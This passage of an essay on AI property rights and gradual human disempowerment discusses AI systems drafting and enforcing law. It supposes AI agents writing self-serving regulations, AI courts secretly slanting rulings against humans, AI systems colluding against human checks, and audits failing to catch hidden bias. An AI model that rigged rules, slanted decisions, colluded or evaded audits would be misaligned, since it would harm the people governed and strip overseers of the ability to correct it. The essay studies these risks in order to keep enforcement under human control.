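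An owner can keep title to a property and still lose nearly all its value to taxation. Suppose a retired baker owns a shop that brings in $40,000 a year in rent. If investors expect a return of 5%, the shop is worth $800,000. A new tax of $36,000 a year would leave her with $4,000, and a buyer would then pay only about $80,000 for the shop. She would lose nine-tenths of the shop's value, and a court that enforced the tax would be following the law.

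AI systems' fear that their own property could be seized next gives a retired baker who produces nothing little protection against taxation. Assadi's argument concerns the seizure of everything a group owns, but owners are used to taxes and new regulations. AI systems could therefore support a heavy tax on shops and houses without casting doubt on who owns the data centres. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments seldom tax foreign companies and immigrants so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The baker offers no such gains, so she can't count on the same restraint.

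Companies could use the profits from AI to lobby for such changes. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Rising prices could also hurt people without any change in the law. If AI companies bid up the price of electricity, someone on a fixed pension might no longer be able to afford heating.

Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this arrangement would move the problem from the economy to politics. The income would still be better than none, and voters could demand it while governments still need them.

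*Gradual Disempowerment* describes these pressures but doesn't estimate how strong or fast they would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long pause would give people time to notice what they were losing and change the rules, as they did with past technologies. But some of this could happen even if AI systems didn't become much more capable, because governments and companies are still far from using everything current systems can do.

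### AI systems that write and apply the law

Humans have already begun to share the work of making law with AI. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with AI, and some federal judges have used it for research and drafting. Humans still have the final say in each case, but their approval matters less if they rarely have the time or knowledge to disagree.

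An AI system that drafts or enforces rules may also have to follow them. Kolt gives the example of an agent that writes lenient cryptocurrency regulations because they make its own transactions easier. He sees an early, harmless form of this in the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, which several Claude models helped draft and which Anthropic asks Claude to interpret. Anthropic invited this help and can still rewrite the document. A legislature that had relied on AI drafting for twenty years might find it much harder to take back the work.

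Having several AI systems check one another may help less than it seems, because most are likely to be built on a handful of models. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10% of unfair rulings. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss about one unfair ruling in 1,000. If they share a model and its blind spots, all three could miss one in ten.

Better enforcement can be a problem too. Suppose a city fines drivers $200 for illegal parking but catches one offence in 50, so that each offence costs a driver $4 on average. An AI system that caught every offence would raise that cost to $200 without any change in the law. Legislators could reduce the fine, but it would be harder to replace the room that patchy enforcement leaves people to protest against a bad law or break it openly. Kolt warns that perfect enforcement could punish people before they had a chance to challenge a rule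 in court.

Human police and soldiers can also refuse orders. Rulers have long had to worry about this, as James II discovered when his supporters deserted him. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to weaken that check. A human ruler with an obedient AI police force could confiscate property without persuading anyone to help, even if the AI systems didn't want power for themselves.

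### Keeping enforcement with humans

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems' rights come with duties, such as not buying weapons or political influence. They accept that the penalties would often look harsh compared with the harm done, but argue that very capable systems would find the rules easy to follow.

These duties could work while human regulators can inspect an AI system and human courts can take its money. If AI systems ran the inspections and the courts, the duties would become promises that AI systems made to one another, and they would have little reason to punish a breach that harmed only humans. Salib and Goldstein point out, in reply to critics who think law can't restrain the powerful, that it guides judges, police and company managers, most of whom follow it without resistance. That is a good answer as long as humans hold those jobs. AI systems' most important duty,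 which Salib and Goldstein don't emphasise, is therefore not to take over the jobs of the people who enforce the other duties.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting how much AI systems can own. The second idea conflicts with Assadi's view that AI systems should have property so that they have a reason to defend property law. Kulveit and colleagues worry that wealthy AI systems would gain the means to change that law. Both effects seem real, and which is larger probably depends on whether humans still control enforcement when AI systems become rich. It would therefore be safer to secure that control before AI systems become rich.

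Assadi also thinks rights would encourage developers to build better-behaved AI systems. If a system could keep its wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building one that would choose to repay them. In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that a company able to do that could also make the system do whatever else the company wanted, so property rights would add little to human safety. Assadi replied that later generations of AI systems may drift from the values of the first, and that humans will need the protection of property law then. But such drift is also a reason not to give those later systems control of the police.

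Human oversight costs money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries to evade any rule that costs them too much. They regard oversight rules as stopgaps unless countries adopt them together, because a country that kept human judges and soldiers might fall behind one that did not. Requiring human oversight of enforcement may cost less than requiring it throughout the economy. A country could let AI systems run its factories and design its medicines while still requiring a human to sign every arrest warrant and every order to seize property.

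A human signature on a ruling offers little protection if the person signing can't judge the case. Suppose AI courts decide a million cases a year, 1% of the rulings are secretly slanted against humans, and human auditors re-examine 1,000 rulings at random. About ten of those 1,000 will be slanted. If the auditors can recognise half of the slanted rulings, they will almost certainly catch at least one. But if the reasoning is so complicated that they recognise only one in a hundred, there is a 90% chance they will catch none. Checking more cases would help, and so would requiring AI courts to give reasons that a human lawyer can follow, even if that makes the courts slower.

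Dividing enforcement among rivals would add some protection. The settlement of 1688 held partly because the Crown, Parliament and the courts could obstruct one another. Governments could buy AI systems for the police, the courts and the army from different developers, and give none of the systems control of the electricity supply. This would fail if the systems had more to gain by combining against humans than by checking one another, which is also the weakness of Hendrycks's AI Leviathan. Humans would need to keep some enforcement power of their own, with officers and judges who regularly worked without AI. People who had not decided a case or run a police station unaided for ten years could hardly take over if the system had to be switched off.
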